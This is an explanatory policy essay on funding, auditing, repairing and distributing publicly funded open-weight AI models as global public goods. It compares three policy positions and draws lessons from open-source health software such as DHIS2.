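# Can publicly funded open AI models be kept safe and maintained as global public goods?

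## Publicly funded open models and what keeping one involves

A publicly funded open model is an AI model that a government, a public university or an international body pays to train and then releases for anyone to download, run and change. Most are language models, which learn from very large collections of text and can then answer questions, translate or summarise. Switzerland, Singapore, Chile and the European Union have paid for such models in recent years, partly to serve languages that commercial models handle badly and partly to depend less on a few foreign companies. Training a model has a budget and an end date, but people may go on using the model for years afterwards on computers its makers have no access to.

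In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a health ministry downloads one of these models and trains it further on its own treatment guidelines, so that nurses in rural clinics can ask it questions in the language they work in. Two years later, someone discovers that the original model misreads certain children's doses, treating the daily total as the amount for each dose. A child on three doses a day would get three times the right quantity. The ministry's extra training happened to correct the mistake for common drugs but not for rare ones.

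Somebody has to notice the problem, perhaps the university that trained the model, a researcher abroad or a nurse. Somebody then has to work out a correction, and by then the university's team may have moved on to other projects. The ministry also has to be told, but the university may not know that the ministry downloaded the model. All of this costs money, and a grant for training a model may not cover repairing it two years later.

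### Public goods and free riding

Economists call something a public good, such as street lighting, when one person can use it without leaving less for others and when it is hard to exclude anyone. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), written for the United Nations University, traces the idea to Paul Samuelson's 1954 work and adds, following Vincent and Elinor Ostrom, that both properties come in degrees. A streaming service can add a viewer at almost no cost but excludes people who do not pay, whereas a fishery is easy to exhaust and hard to keep people out of.

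Public goods are hard to fund because users can benefit without paying, which is called free riding. Suppose ten ministries use the same model, and testing and repairing it costs $1 million a year. This work saves each ministry $300,000 in harm and rework, or $3 million in all. No ministry would pay for it alone, because it would spend $1 million to save $300,000. If all ten split the bill, each pays $100,000 and comes out $200,000 ahead. But a ministry that stops paying still gets the repaired model, so it comes out $300,000 ahead while the other nine pay about $111,000 each.

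As more ministries drop out, each remaining ministry's share grows. With four paying, each would owe $250,000 and still gain a little. With three, each would owe about $333,000, which is more than the service is worth to them, so it would end. A group of four might hold together, since each member knows the service would end if it left, but every ministry would rather be one of the six that don't pay. A ministry can drop out without acting in bad faith, because if its budget is tight and its model already works, it has better uses for $100,000.

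Some parts of a model fit the definition better than others. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and whoever has them can run and change the model. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, fills about 140 gigabytes. A second ministry can copy the file without taking anything from the first, and once the file is public nobody can withdraw it. The weights are therefore close to a pure public good. The chips that run the model are not, because computing capacity in use for a nurse's question in one country is unavailable to a nurse in another. The time of engineers and support staff is limited in the same way.

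Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Private or Public*, call language models "quasi-public goods" because a model can serve millions of people at almost no extra cost per person, while its owner can still restrict access. Their theory includes a congestion point, the level of use at which a service reaches capacity. For a downloaded model, that point depends on each user's own hardware. They also derive that a profit-seeking firm will restrict access more than is best for society, which is the usual argument for public funding of models. That argument doesn't cover who repairs a model once access is free.

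Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, addresses upkeep more directly. He argues that copying a dataset does not diminish it, but that somebody must do the work of curating, documenting and hosting it and defending its licence. He would therefore treat data and weights as a commons, a shared resource whose users govern it together, and he borrows Elinor Ostrom's principles for commons that last. One is that the rules on taking must match the rules on contributing, because a commons whose members take without giving is unstable. Another is that there must be a clear boundary around who belongs. A model that anyone may download has no such boundary around its users, so the steward (the body that answers for the shared version, its releases and its fixes) cannot simply require contributions and expel those who don't make them. It can at most build a membership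 around maintenance and accept that outsiders will benefit.

Financing is harder still when the public good is global. Stinckwich and colleagues call a public good global when its benefits extend across countries and generations, so that where people live hardly determines whether they benefit. No government can tax everyone who uses a Swiss model the way a city taxes its residents for street lamps, so either Swiss taxpayers or a donor must pay to keep the model safe for a nurse in Malawi, or the work won't get done. In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, UN member states undertook to "develop, disseminate and maintain" open AI models by 2030, but they left the work to "multi-stakeholder cooperation" and made no particular party responsible for it.

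A global public good also doesn't serve everyone equally well. Tshilidzi Marwala, the university's rector, writes in the foreword to the same work that releasing a system under an open licence is not the same as making it accessible to those who need it most, because the data, machines and expertise needed to run it are often elsewhere.

### What a release contains

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, even if its makers publish nothing else. A fully open model also comes with its training code and either its training data or enough documentation to rebuild that data. This difference matters for maintenance. An outsider who suspects that a model gives wrong drug doses can do little more than test it repeatedly if she has only the weights. With the training data, she can also search for the faulty passages, see how often they occur and work out which other drugs are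 probably affected. Few institutions, however, have the computing power to retrain the model based on what she finds.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data, to suit it to a task, language or place. It costs far less than the original training, so a ministry can afford it. The result is called a derivative, as is a model made by merging two models or by compressing one to fit a smaller machine. People can also make derivatives from other derivatives. A district hospital might compress the ministry's model to run on a phone, for example. The compressed model could still have the dosing fault, and the hospital would be two steps away from anyone who knows where the fault came from.

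Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from doing harm. Some are in the weights, such as a trained habit of refusing certain requests or of advising the nurse to call a doctor. Others are outside the model, such as a filter on its answers, ordinary software that checks each figure against a dose table, or a rule that a pharmacist must sign off. Downloading the weights gives the ministry only the safeguards trained into them, which later fine-tuning can weaken, so the ministry has to supply the others itself.

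People who write standards disagree about how to grade openness. The Open Source Initiative, which keeps the best-known definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in October 2024 that a system either meets or fails. Users must be free to use, study, modify and share the system, and they must receive its parameters, its code and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework sorts releases into classes instead. Stinckwich and colleagues favour the framework as a common vocabulary because the people they consulted treated openness as a spectrum across code, weights, data and documentation. Their survey had 37 participants, a small sample for measuring world opinion. The debate was still going in November 2026, when the programme in the Open Knowledge Foundation's *Attribution,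 Commons and Open Source AI* (2026) included a session on whether distinguishing open weights from open-source AI is useful at all.

### The four jobs of upkeep

Once a model has first been released as a file on a server, keeping it safe and useful takes four more jobs: auditing it, fixing it, delivering the fix and adapting the model to local use. These jobs need different people, and free riding affects some jobs more than others.

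An audit is a structured search for flaws, by the steward or by outsiders, whose findings are recorded and followed up. An audit of the nurses' model could involve asking it several hundred dosing questions, having pharmacists mark the answers, and repeating the test whenever the guidelines change. Running the questions costs little, but pharmacists who also speak the language are scarce.

Fixing means finding a change that removes the fault without causing new ones. In ordinary software, a programmer corrects the faulty line and releases a patch. A model has no line of code that holds the children's dose, so its steward can instead train it further on corrected examples, clean the data and retrain from an earlier point, or add an external check that catches bad figures. Retraining requires computing power and people who remember how they built the model.

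Delivery means getting the fix into the copies that people use. The ministry's copy is self-hosted, meaning it runs on the ministry's own machines, so the steward cannot update it remotely. It is also a derivative, so the ministry would lose its fine-tuning if it switched to the corrected original. It would normally have to repeat the fine-tuning on the new release and test the result again.

Before any of that, the steward has to know whom to tell. In 2026 the Digital Public Goods Alliance, which keeps a register of open software, data and AI, studied where governments use 18 of the registered software products. Governments can adopt such software without permission, and its owners often never hear of it. The Alliance had to combine desk research, the owners' records and independent checks to find 244 active deployments in 103 countries. Downloading a model's weights is much easier than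 installing a national health information system, so model stewards probably know less about their users than these software owners do.

Adaptation means fitting the model to local languages, drug lists and ways of working. It starts with the ministry's first fine-tuning and continues as the guidelines change. Most of the benefit stays in the country that does the work, so a ministry has good reason to pay for its own adaptation. Audits and fixes of the original model, however, benefit everyone who uses it, including those who paid nothing, so the arithmetic of the ten ministries applies fully to that work.

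### The Digital Public Goods Standard

The nearest thing to an official test in this field is the Digital Public Goods Standard. The governments of Norway and Sierra Leone, UNICEF and the Indian think tank iSPIRT set up the Alliance in late 2019, after a UN panel had called for more sharing of digital technology. To enter its registry, a product must satisfy nine indicators:

- relevance to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals
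- an approved open licence
- clear ownership
- independence from closed components, or open alternatives to them
- documentation
- a way to extract non-personal data in an open format
- compliance with privacy and other laws
- adherence to open standards and good practice
- design that anticipates and prevents harm

This requires more than the economists' definition, under which a public good doesn't have to be beneficial. Malicious software that anyone can copy meets that definition but would not be admitted to the registry.

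The Alliance wrote these indicators for software and data, and they don't fit AI well. Stinckwich and colleagues give three reasons: the origin and licensing of training data are often unclear, nobody can tell from the source code alone how a model will behave, and much of the harm arises after release, where people deploy the model. In 2025 the Alliance adopted rules for AI systems. According to *AI systems as digital public goods* (Mirón Torres, 2025), developers must openly license their training, validation and testing data, along with the code and the model. They must document intended users, uses outside the model's scope, and known weaknesses and failure modes. They must also show how they tested for bias, fairness, transparency and security, and what they did about any potential harm they found.

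The Alliance's strictest clause requires the data itself, while the Open Source Initiative accepts detailed information about it. A model whose makers publish instructions for rebuilding their dataset, but not the texts, could therefore count as fully open in the usual sense and still fail the Alliance's test. In *Navigating Alignment in AI Systems as DPGs*, Gimpel and Mirón Torres (2026) defend the requirement as a threshold that a system either meets or does not, and they reject the spectrum that the UN University's researchers prefer. They concede that few systems qualify and that some useful ones trained on sensitive data cannot. The UN University researchers would instead allow controlled access to such data. In June 2026 the Alliance was reviewing the clause.

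For general-purpose models, the Alliance has the stronger argument, at least on repair, because open data lets outsiders trace a fault to its source. But its rule works badly for the nurses. If the ministry fine-tuned its model on patient records, it could get the result recognized only by publishing those records, which the privacy indicator would rightly prohibit.

The Digital Public Goods Alliance's *DPG Registry* lists only three AI systems among 243 digital public goods, or about one in eighty. The registry held 241 entries at the start of 2026, and the Alliance's *Unlocking the potential of open-source to drive real-world impact* puts the total at 259 by November, so the count of three probably dates from somewhere in between. In a foreword published in June 2026, Marwala wrote that no AI system had won formal recognition, though the executive summary of the same work refers to "very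 few" that meet the Standard. The foreword's statement is no longer true, and it may already have been out of date when it was published.

Recognition lasts a year, after which the Alliance reassesses the product. This gives the Standard limited control over what happens to the product over time. None of the nine indicators requires the owner to keep fixing faults for a set period. Gimpel (2024), in *Toward public interest AI*, notes that the Standard does not monitor how people use recognised products. Stinckwich and colleagues find the same gap in the recommendations of the Alliance's expert group on AI. The group's proposals deal mainly with what developers must submit, and provide no independent body to verify it and no clear route to redress for people harmed by a system. The group also advised against accepting licences that forbid harmful uses, arguing that nobody can enforce them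 well enough. That seems right, but it leaves nothing to replace those licences once a model is released.

### The models, and the software that came before them

The models below are among the best known that public money has paid for, wholly or in part.

| Model | Main funder | Steward | Openness at first release | First release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss federal government, through its technical universities | EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre | Fully open | 2025 |
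| EuroLLM | European Union | Consortium of European universities and companies | Open-weight | 2024 |
| SEA-LION | Government of Singapore | AI Singapore, a national research programme | Open-weight | 2023 |
| Latam-GPT | Chilean public funds and the development bank CAF | CENIA, Chile's national AI centre | Open-weight | 2026 |
| OLMo | Philanthropy, with US National Science Foundation money since 2025 | Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit | Fully open | 2024 |

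OLMo is a borderline case because private donations built the institute behind it. SEA-LION raises a different complication, because its later versions are open-weight models from companies such as Google and Meta that AI Singapore adapts to Southeast Asian languages. If a dosing fault came in with the company's weights, the public steward would be in much the same position as the ministry. It could test and retrain the model, but it could not search the original data for the cause.

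No model in the table is much more than three years old, so the examples here of a decade of upkeep come from open-source health software. DHIS2, whose development the University of Oslo leads, gathers and analyses routine health statistics for dozens of health ministries. Volunteers and small firms have maintained OpenEMR, a record and practice-management system for clinics, since the early 2000s. OpenMRS, a medical record platform, began in 2004 with clinics treating HIV in Africa. OpenLMIS tracks medicines and vaccines through national supply chains, mostly in African countries.

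They make a good comparison because their circumstances closely resemble the nurses' case. Health ministries run this software on their own servers, adapt it to their needs and rely on a distant steward for the shared version, often with donors paying. About three-quarters of the deployments that the Digital Public Goods Alliance counted across its 18 products were in low- and lower-middle-income countries.

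Open models are least like open-source software when they need repair. A programmer can read DHIS2's code, change a line and predict most of the effects. But nobody can find a children's dose by reading a model's 70 billion parameters, and correcting one answer may disrupt others that no one thought to test. DHIS2's record is therefore a better guide to who pays and who helps ministries with problems than to whether a fix will hold.

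## Three answers to the question

Researchers and policy writers have given three main answers to whether publicly funded open AI models can stay safe and useful for years. Supporters of "public AI" think they can if public institutions look after each model for its whole life. Advocates of a release limit think they can't, at least above some level of capability, because nobody can take back a model once it is released. Others want governments to leave training to someone else and spend public money on adapting, testing and hosting existing models.

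These positions overlap. One person could want public institutions to maintain modest models, oppose the open release of very powerful ones, and still advise a small country to start from somebody else's weights. But supporters of each position see a different main problem. Supporters of public AI think it is mostly a shortage of money and institutions, which governments could remedy. Advocates of a limit think it is that developers can't control a model once others have downloaded it. People who favour adaptation think governments are paying for the wrong stage of the work.

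### Yes, if public institutions look after the whole life of the model

Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) make the fullest case for public AI in *If open source is to win, it must go public*, a position paper for a leading machine-learning conference. Several of them work for organisations that build or promote public AI. They begin by arguing that open-source software succeeded because a competent programmer with an ordinary computer could use it, change it and share the result, so the people who benefited from it could also contribute.

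Large models break that cycle in three places. Training one takes thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Turning the trained model into a useful assistant takes further training on people's ratings and conversations, which companies collect from their own users and rarely share. Every answer the model gives then uses computing power somebody has to pay for. Tan and colleagues conclude that weights alone are of little use to most people, and that open-source AI won't produce public goods on its own the way other open-source software did.

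They compare such a model to a lighthouse whose light is free to every passing ship but is funded by dues from ships that use the port. In the same way, the weights could be free while users of a hosted service paid towards upkeep. This would ease the problem of the ten ministries, because a ministry that stopped paying would lose the hosted service, but it wouldn't remove the problem, because the ministry could still download the weights for free.

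The programme has four principles. Public money should cover a model's further training, deployment and operation as well as its initial training, and the data for all of these. Everyone, including researchers and communities with few resources, should be able to build on competitive models. Institutions that answer to the public should provide, host and maintain the models. Finally, governments should encourage or require private companies to make commitments on openness, safety and community control.

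Tan and colleagues also admit, more plainly than most advocates of openness, that open models are often less safe than closed ones. Many are research products that nobody prepared for everyday use. Looking for dangerous behaviour, training it out and watching for new harms all take steady investment, which volunteers and underfunded groups can't reliably provide. Developers also make many of the decisions that affect safety when they choose the training data, long before anyone downloads the weights. Tan and colleagues see this as a reason to fund the maker for longer. It also means that an outside group taking over an abandoned model would start at a disadvantage.

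Some of what Tan and colleagues want already exists on a small scale. The Public AI Inference Utility, a non-profit, runs Switzerland's Apertus and other public models for anyone to use, on computing power donated from several countries. Tan and colleagues also want funders to require access for auditors. They cite a proposed audit scale that runs from level 1, limited outside testing with restricted access, to level 4, which would be strong enough to support an international treaty. They put most current audits of private models at level 1 and think public funding could make level 3 or 4 normal.

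Public hosting would change more for the nurses than any other part of the plan. If their clinics used a copy run by a public body, its steward could correct the dosing fault once and every clinic would have the correction the same day. But the nurses' questions, which might include details about patients, would leave the ministry's machines, and a clinic without a working connection would have no model.

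In *Public AI*, a white paper for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung and the think tank Open Future, Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues (2025) set a more specific goal. They want governments to ensure that at least one fully open model always has abilities close to those of the best proprietary systems. They call this a "capstone" model and would surround it with smaller models for particular public tasks. An institution would coordinate the work on computing power, data and models, because they think public money achieves less when it is spent on only one of these.

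A summary on the OECD's website, also titled *Public AI*, adds that the purpose is to reduce dependence on commercial systems rather than to compete with them. That seems to conflict with the goal of a model near the frontier, but the two aims are compatible if the capstone is mainly a fallback. A health service might never use it, but could bargain harder with a supplier because it existed. A fallback has to work when someone needs it, so on this reading upkeep is more important than the first release.

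The white paper also grades projects on a six-level scale of "publicness", based on their openness, purpose and control. The example at the top level is Spain's Alia, which has public data, models and computers. OLMo is one level below because it relies on commercial computing. Maintenance isn't one of the three criteria, so a model could reach the top level even if nobody is paid to repair it.

A third proposal, *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025), is the most critical of existing public models. The economist Diane Coyle is one of its co-authors. *Airbus for AI* argues that countries such as Sweden, Singapore and Spain have funded a scattered set of models that people are, in effect, "not actually using", because the labs have powerful computers but lack product skills and investment capital, and worry about legal risk. State support hasn't solved the problem of low use for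 private firms either. The chatbot of Mistral, France's best-known AI company, had less than 4% of the French market in mid-2025.

Their remedy follows the example of Airbus, which European governments created when none of their national aircraft makers could match the American ones. A shared public company would train models and offer one service, while a body in each country would handle local languages, data centres and dealings with the public. They would begin with only four laboratories. Because adequate open models already exist, the company would first build demand for those rather than start by training a $2 billion model. This brings their version of public AI close to the case for adaptation.

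Download figures partly support the complaint about usage. In late January 2026, according to Tan and colleagues, one of Meta's Llama models had about 6 million downloads a month on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, while a comparable OLMo model had 170,000. But they also report 14 million a month for CLAP, a model linking sound and text that the non-profit LAION trained on public supercomputers. Downloads are a rough measure of use, since automated systems may fetch the same file repeatedly, and CLAP is a component for other software rather than an assistant. Still, public computing has clearly produced things that people use. Low use also matters for safety, because when a model has few users, few people might notice an error such as a wrong dose.

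One objection is that public technology projects are often slow, attract too few skilled people and end up serving whichever group gains control of them. Tan and colleagues accept this concern but point to GPS, the internet, the Hubble telescope and CERN, the European physics laboratory. These examples show that governments can run demanding technical systems for decades when they budget for operating them. They are weaker evidence about a university with a grant to train one model. The Public AI Inference Utility relies on donated computing, which suggests that Apertus, at least, doesn't yet have lasting public support. Tan and colleagues answer that governments already spend a great deal on buying AI and could redirect some of that money. This seems the most promising part of their case, because it doesn't require any ministry to find new money.

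### No, or not beyond some level of capability

Advocates of a release limit start from the fact that more money wouldn't change what happens when somebody downloads a model. The most careful account of the problem is in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey of the evidence written for governments, which has a section on open-weight models. The report doesn't call for a ban, but others use its premises to argue for a limit.

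First, release is permanent. Hosting sites can delete a model, which deters casual users, but a determined person can find a saved copy. Second, developers can't easily monitor what people do with copies on their own machines. Third, anyone who has the weights can remove a model's safeguards much more easily than a user of a closed model can. The report also notes that a company hosting a closed model can correct it for all users at once, which the developer of an open model can't do.

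The argument for a limit adds the premise that more capable models can do more harm. A model that writes poor Mongolian poetry does little damage whoever uses it, while one that could substantially help someone make a biological weapon might do enormous damage in the hands of a few people. Maintenance doesn't help in the second case, because users choose whether to install a corrected version. A ministry will install one it hears about, but someone who values the dangerous version will keep it. If a developer can't repair a mistake of that size after release, it has to prevent the mistake when deciding whether to release the model.

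*Beyond the Binary* (2026) takes this position. It describes open-weight models as having "no undo button" and warns against taking the lack of catastrophic misuse to date as evidence of safety. But it also objects to grouping all open models together, because even the ten most downloaded differ widely in capability and risk. It recommends that policymakers treat "open-weight advanced AI" as a separate category and make openness there depend on demonstrated safety. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the risks as spreading "internationally and irreversibly", and so treats misuse of open models as a shared problem for all countries. Its priorities include testing for the most harm a determined person could do with a model.

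Some developers already act as if there were a limit to what should be released openly. Meta, for years the leading American supplier of open weights, held back its Muse Spark model in 2026. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, an analysis by one of the compilers of an index of government AI projects, reports that Muse Spark's chemical and biological capabilities had crossed Meta's "high risk" threshold before Meta added protections. Meta's head of AI said the model was not suitable for open release in its current form. Even Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter in favour of open weights, concedes that developers cannot control weights once they have released them.

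The disagreement is therefore mainly about how much the permanence of release matters. In the best-known reply, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in 2024 that the right measure is marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what people could already do with search engines, closed models and other existing tools. If any library already has the instructions a model gives for some crime, releasing the model changes little. They found that most studies of misuse at the time had not made this comparison.

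On that test, most public models of recent years look harmless. Suppose a university releases a model that is generally weaker than several others already available for download. Someone planning harm would gain nothing by choosing it, but a clinic might gain a good deal if it handled the local language better. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the benefits may outweigh the added risk for models that aren't capable enough to be dangerous.

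It also points out that the test doesn't account for how small increases in risk add up. If each new release raised the overall risk by, say, 2% compared with what was available the day before, every release would look acceptable, but the risk would double after 35 of them because each becomes part of the baseline for the next. Estimating the increase is also hard, since it depends on what other people later do with the model. A government could track the accumulated risk by comparing each release with the models available on a fixed starting date as well as with the latest ones, but it would then face the harder task of deciding which release to stop.

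Supporters of a capstone model can also take less reassurance from the marginal test, because a public model near the frontier might be among the first open models with its abilities, leaving little to compare it with. For such a model, Sieker and colleagues' goal conflicts directly with the argument for a limit. Modest models such as today's Apertus can satisfy both, but a more ambitious public programme would at some point have to choose between keeping up with the frontier and releasing everything.

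Another reply is that openness makes models safer. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reports on a meeting of more than 45 researchers and practitioners that Columbia University and Mozilla held in San Francisco in November 2024. The participants argued that outsiders can examine an open model, that many groups can develop protections without waiting for its maker, and that people from different cultures can decide what counts as harm. They also treated safety as a property of the whole system around a model. The same model might be dangerous as an unsupervised adviser but safe when a pharmacist checks every figure.

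They also make the smaller point that whoever runs an open model decides when it changes, whereas the company behind a closed model can alter it without warning. This matters a great deal to a health ministry. If the ministry has spent six months testing its model on dosing questions, it may prefer a version that nobody can update from outside. Advocates of a limit consider this lack of remote control a danger, but it also partly protects the ministry.

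François and colleagues acknowledge that there are too few safety tests in languages other than English, that the people most exposed to harm have too little say, and that developers who use open models often have to assemble protections that come ready-made with closed ones. Their comparison of open models with ordinary software is weaker than it first appears. It draws on computer security, where most specialists think that publishing tools helps defenders more than attackers. The Centre for Future Generations argues in *Towards European open digital ecosystems* that public review makes ordinary software more secure, but public weights also let users remove a model's protections. Both can be true, since outsiders may find more flaws in an open model and its steward may still be unable to correct every copy.

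Two replies from 2026 question whether open models are the right target. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026) argues that the greatest danger is AI that helps build ever more powerful AI, that this is happening inside the leading companies, and that governments can stop it without banning open weights. danielms discloses working for a company that serves open-weight models, and does not address misuse by ordinary criminals. The other reply, in the law and policy journal Just Security, argues that if the United States shut down its open-weight development, governments and universities elsewhere would build on Chinese models instead. This is a good argument against one country acting alone, but a weaker one against a common limit, which is roughly what the Singapore researchers' language of shared interest suggests.

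Overall, the case for a limit is strong for the most capable models and weak for nearly everything that public money has produced so far. But irreversibility also makes the dosing fault permanent in every copy that nobody updates, and a capability threshold would not solve this problem. The fault is no less dangerous in a weak model, and a less capable model may well make more such mistakes.

### Spend the money on models that others have trained

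People who favour adaptation mainly cite cost. Catherine Thorbecke, a columnist on Asian technology, called the dream of a national model a trap in the Taipei Times (2025), because building one takes billions of dollars, scarce chips and many engineers. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that the United States and China control more than 90% of the world's AI data-centre capacity. On this view, most countries that try to catch up will spend heavily and end up with a model that few people choose.

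The next premise is that governments don't have to train their own models. Companies already give away capable weights, which a government can download, adapt to its languages and run on its own machines. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sets out the options for governments, from paying a company for each use to training a model from scratch. The team includes people from AI Singapore and EPFL, which have both developed public models. They find that adapting an open model is far cheaper than training one and still gives the government full control over the adapted weights and where they run.

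A last premise is that the public benefits from using models rather than owning them. Thorbecke would spend the money on tools for health care, finance and public services, and on local machines to run them, since where a model was trained matters less if a country can run it at home. The Blair Institute likewise thinks that governing, adapting and applying a model matters more than owning it. In January 2026, India's Economic Survey, in *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*, favoured building systems for particular sectors over chasing the largest models. ICTworks, a site on technology in international development, makes the same case for poorer countries.

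These writers stress adaptation and hosting more than testing, though shared money may do the most good in testing. The Center for Global Development's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* shows what shared work on testing could look like. The think tank brought together 30 experts because technical teams tended to measure how well a product worked and neglect its effects, while people who study effects often neglected the technology. The experts agreed on a standard set of practices, which a ministry could use no matter who had trained its model.

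Thorbecke's main example is Egune AI, a Mongolian company. Its first model, in 2023, wrote good Mongolian poetry, but its general knowledge was "almost zero", according to the company's founder. A later model with 70 billion parameters did better, yet the company had only about 20,000 daily users and was still looking for a way to make a profit. The founder started the company because foreign chatbots handled Mongolian badly and the market was too small for anyone else to care. But adaptation works best when the base model already knows some of the language, and the smallest languages are the least likely to have such a model.

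Many governments have chosen adaptation anyway. The index that Consensus Drift draws on covers 50 government-backed language-model projects outside the United States and China, as of January 2026. Of the 40 that disclose how they built their models, 19 adapted an existing open model, 17 started from scratch and 4 did both. Some of the 23 that adapted a model used more than one, for a total of 36 base models. Of those 36, 14 were Llama models and nearly two-thirds came from American companies. Chile's Latam-GPT is one of the projects that used Llama. Ukraine chose Google's Gemma for its national model, according to an article on the Tony Blair Institute's website.

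The best reply, based on the same figures, is that adapting an existing model avoids a cost but makes a government dependent on the model's developer. A government that builds on Llama needs Meta to keep releasing open models, and the company's decision on Muse Spark showed that it might not. Alibaba, whose Qwen models gained one new government project in each quarter of 2025, has signalled that it might make a similar change. The Centre for Future Generations warns that Europeans who adopt Chinese models uncritically would only be replacing one dependence with another.

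States as well as companies can restrict access to models. In June, Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) described the fallout from a US decision to put export controls on Anthropic's newest models. Weeks later, CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, cited reports that China's commerce ministry had met Alibaba and two other companies to discuss curbing foreign access to their best models, possibly by barring their public release. In August, Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) pointed out that observers had predicted such a crackdown since early 2025, but that open releases had continued. Governments that rely on these releases still have no say in whether they continue.

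There is a good reply to the objection about dependence. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) observes that an agency can adapt OpenAI's open-weight models and run them on machines cut off from the internet, without dealing with OpenAI. The American controls applied to Anthropic's models, which customers reach through the company, and no government can restrict a file already on a ministry's disk in the same way. The main criticism of open release is that it can't be reversed, but this also protects agencies that adapt the models from losing access to them. Dependence is therefore a more serious objection to the Blair Institute's full programme, which gives priority to securing access to the most advanced models, than to Thorbecke's advice to run models locally.

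The insurance covers only the version the ministry already has. If the company stops releasing weights, the ministry must make all later repairs itself. It may also be unable to trace a fault to its cause because, as Lu and colleagues caution, most models described as open-source are only open-weight. *Thomson* (2026), a worked example of adapting open models for national use, adds that models adapted this way have usually lost some of their other skills. It concludes that an institution needs more technical ability than it takes to host a model or fine-tune it narrowly. If so, adapting a model properly costs less than training one but still requires a sizable budget.

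Others dispute the premise about cost. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) modelled four arrangements of chips over training periods of 90 and 150 days, and found that Brazil and Mexico could afford to train usable models below the frontier. The billions Thorbecke cites are the price of competing with the leading companies, which a ministry that wants reliable answers about medicines doesn't need to do. Features and Targets' *Against Comparative Advantage* cites South Korea, which built a steel industry when it seemed to have no advantage in steel. By 1985 its producer POSCO had lower costs than its Japanese rival Nippon Steel. But POSCO could cover its costs by selling steel, while a model that a government gives away brings in no comparable revenue. The example is therefore better evidence for industrial policy than for a free public good.

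James Landay of Stanford University takes a middle position in Stanford HAI's *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*. He thinks most countries will have to accept some dependence but should plan how to reduce it. For a single ministry with a limited budget, that probably means adapting an existing model now. The choice is less clear for a group of countries, because if every government adapts a model and none trains one, they all rely on companies that have no obligations to them. If one government trained a fully open model, the others could build on it and trace its faults.

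### Where the answers part

The three positions differ on seven points. Not all of their supporters have addressed every point, so some entries below are inferences from their arguments.

| Point in dispute | Public institutions for the model's whole life | A limit on open release | Adapting existing models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who finds flaws | Public auditors with access to data and training records | Mainly the developer, before release, because later use is hard to see | Local testers, usually with the weights alone |
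| Whether anyone can fix them | Yes, if the original team keeps its staff and computing power | Not for people who prefer the flawed version | In part, though the cause may stay hidden |
| Whether fixes arrive | At once where a public body hosts the model | Never in every copy | Wherever the government runs the model itself |
| Who controls adaptation | Public bodies in each country, working from a shared model | In practice anyone, including people who mean harm | The government, within the limits of a base it did not choose |
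| Whether the model stays useful | Yes, if countries pool their money | Perhaps, but a better model comes closer to the limit | Yes, while companies keep releasing weights |
| Who pays | Taxpayers, perhaps with fees for hosted use | Developers pay for testing, and the public bears any harm | Companies pay for training, and governments for the rest |
| What happens when payment stops | Hosting and fixes end, but the weights remain | Copies circulate with nobody responsible for them | The local version stops improving |

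The other points depend on whether a model can be corrected reliably and whether the corrections reach the copies in use. If nobody can correct a model reliably, paying a steward for ten years achieves much less than supporters of public AI hope, and adapting somebody else's model carries the same risk. If corrections hold but rarely reach the copies in use, the case for public hosting becomes stronger than the case for public training. If corrections both hold and reach those copies, most of the remaining disagreement about modest models is over funding, on which the health software has the longest record.

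## Who finds the flaws and who must report them

Open-source programmers have long assumed that somebody will notice a fault because anyone can read the code. Participants in the Columbia and Mozilla meeting argued much the same about open models. The health software gives some idea of how many people actually look for faults, and why.

About 60 countries used DHIS2 by 2019, according to *The Security Risks of DHIS2* (Brandsvoll, 2019), a University of Oslo master's thesis based on a penetration test, which is an authorised attack meant to expose weaknesses. A second Oslo student compared DHIS2, as it stood in late 2019, with a checklist of roughly 300 security requirements. The student's summary for other users, *A Security Assessment of DHIS2 using OWASP's Application Security Verification Standard*, notes that nobody had systematically audited DHIS2 before. The results were partly inconclusive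 because the student skipped many requirements for lack of participants, and staff sometimes contradicted each other. The student also thought that developers would probably build a feature many users want before a protection nobody has asked about, and that the pressure to put security first therefore has to come from management.

Few outsiders are publicly credited with reporting flaws in DHIS2. Its *Security Hall of Fame* lists four people who made reports between February 2021 and June 2022, one of them about the website rather than the software. There may have been more, since reporters can decline the credit. Under DHIS2's *Vulnerability Reporting & Disclosure Policy*, anyone can email the security team, which aims to reply within 10 working days but doesn't pay for reports. The policy excludes servers that ministries run themselves, so a researcher who finds one badly configured has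 to find and contact the ministry.

The Oslo team relies on automated tools as well as volunteers. The tools continuously scan the code for common weaknesses, according to DHIS2's *Trust Center*. But a full outside examination took place because a large organisation was considering a new use for the software.

### UNICEF's audit of DHIS2

UNICEF, the UN children's agency, wanted to know which open software could register births and deaths. It commissioned the Guardian Project, a group that builds privacy tools for people at risk, to examine DHIS2, which wasn't designed for that job. The auditors first spoke to the Oslo team in April 2023 and reported in April 2024.

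Guardian Project's *DHIS2 Evaluation Report* (2024) has five parts. The auditors first assessed the team and its documentation, then read the source code for security flaws, reviewed the design of the whole application, ran a penetration test on their own copy, and checked how administrators install and operate it. They judged DHIS2 "stable and ready to implement", although it would need much more work to become a civil registry.

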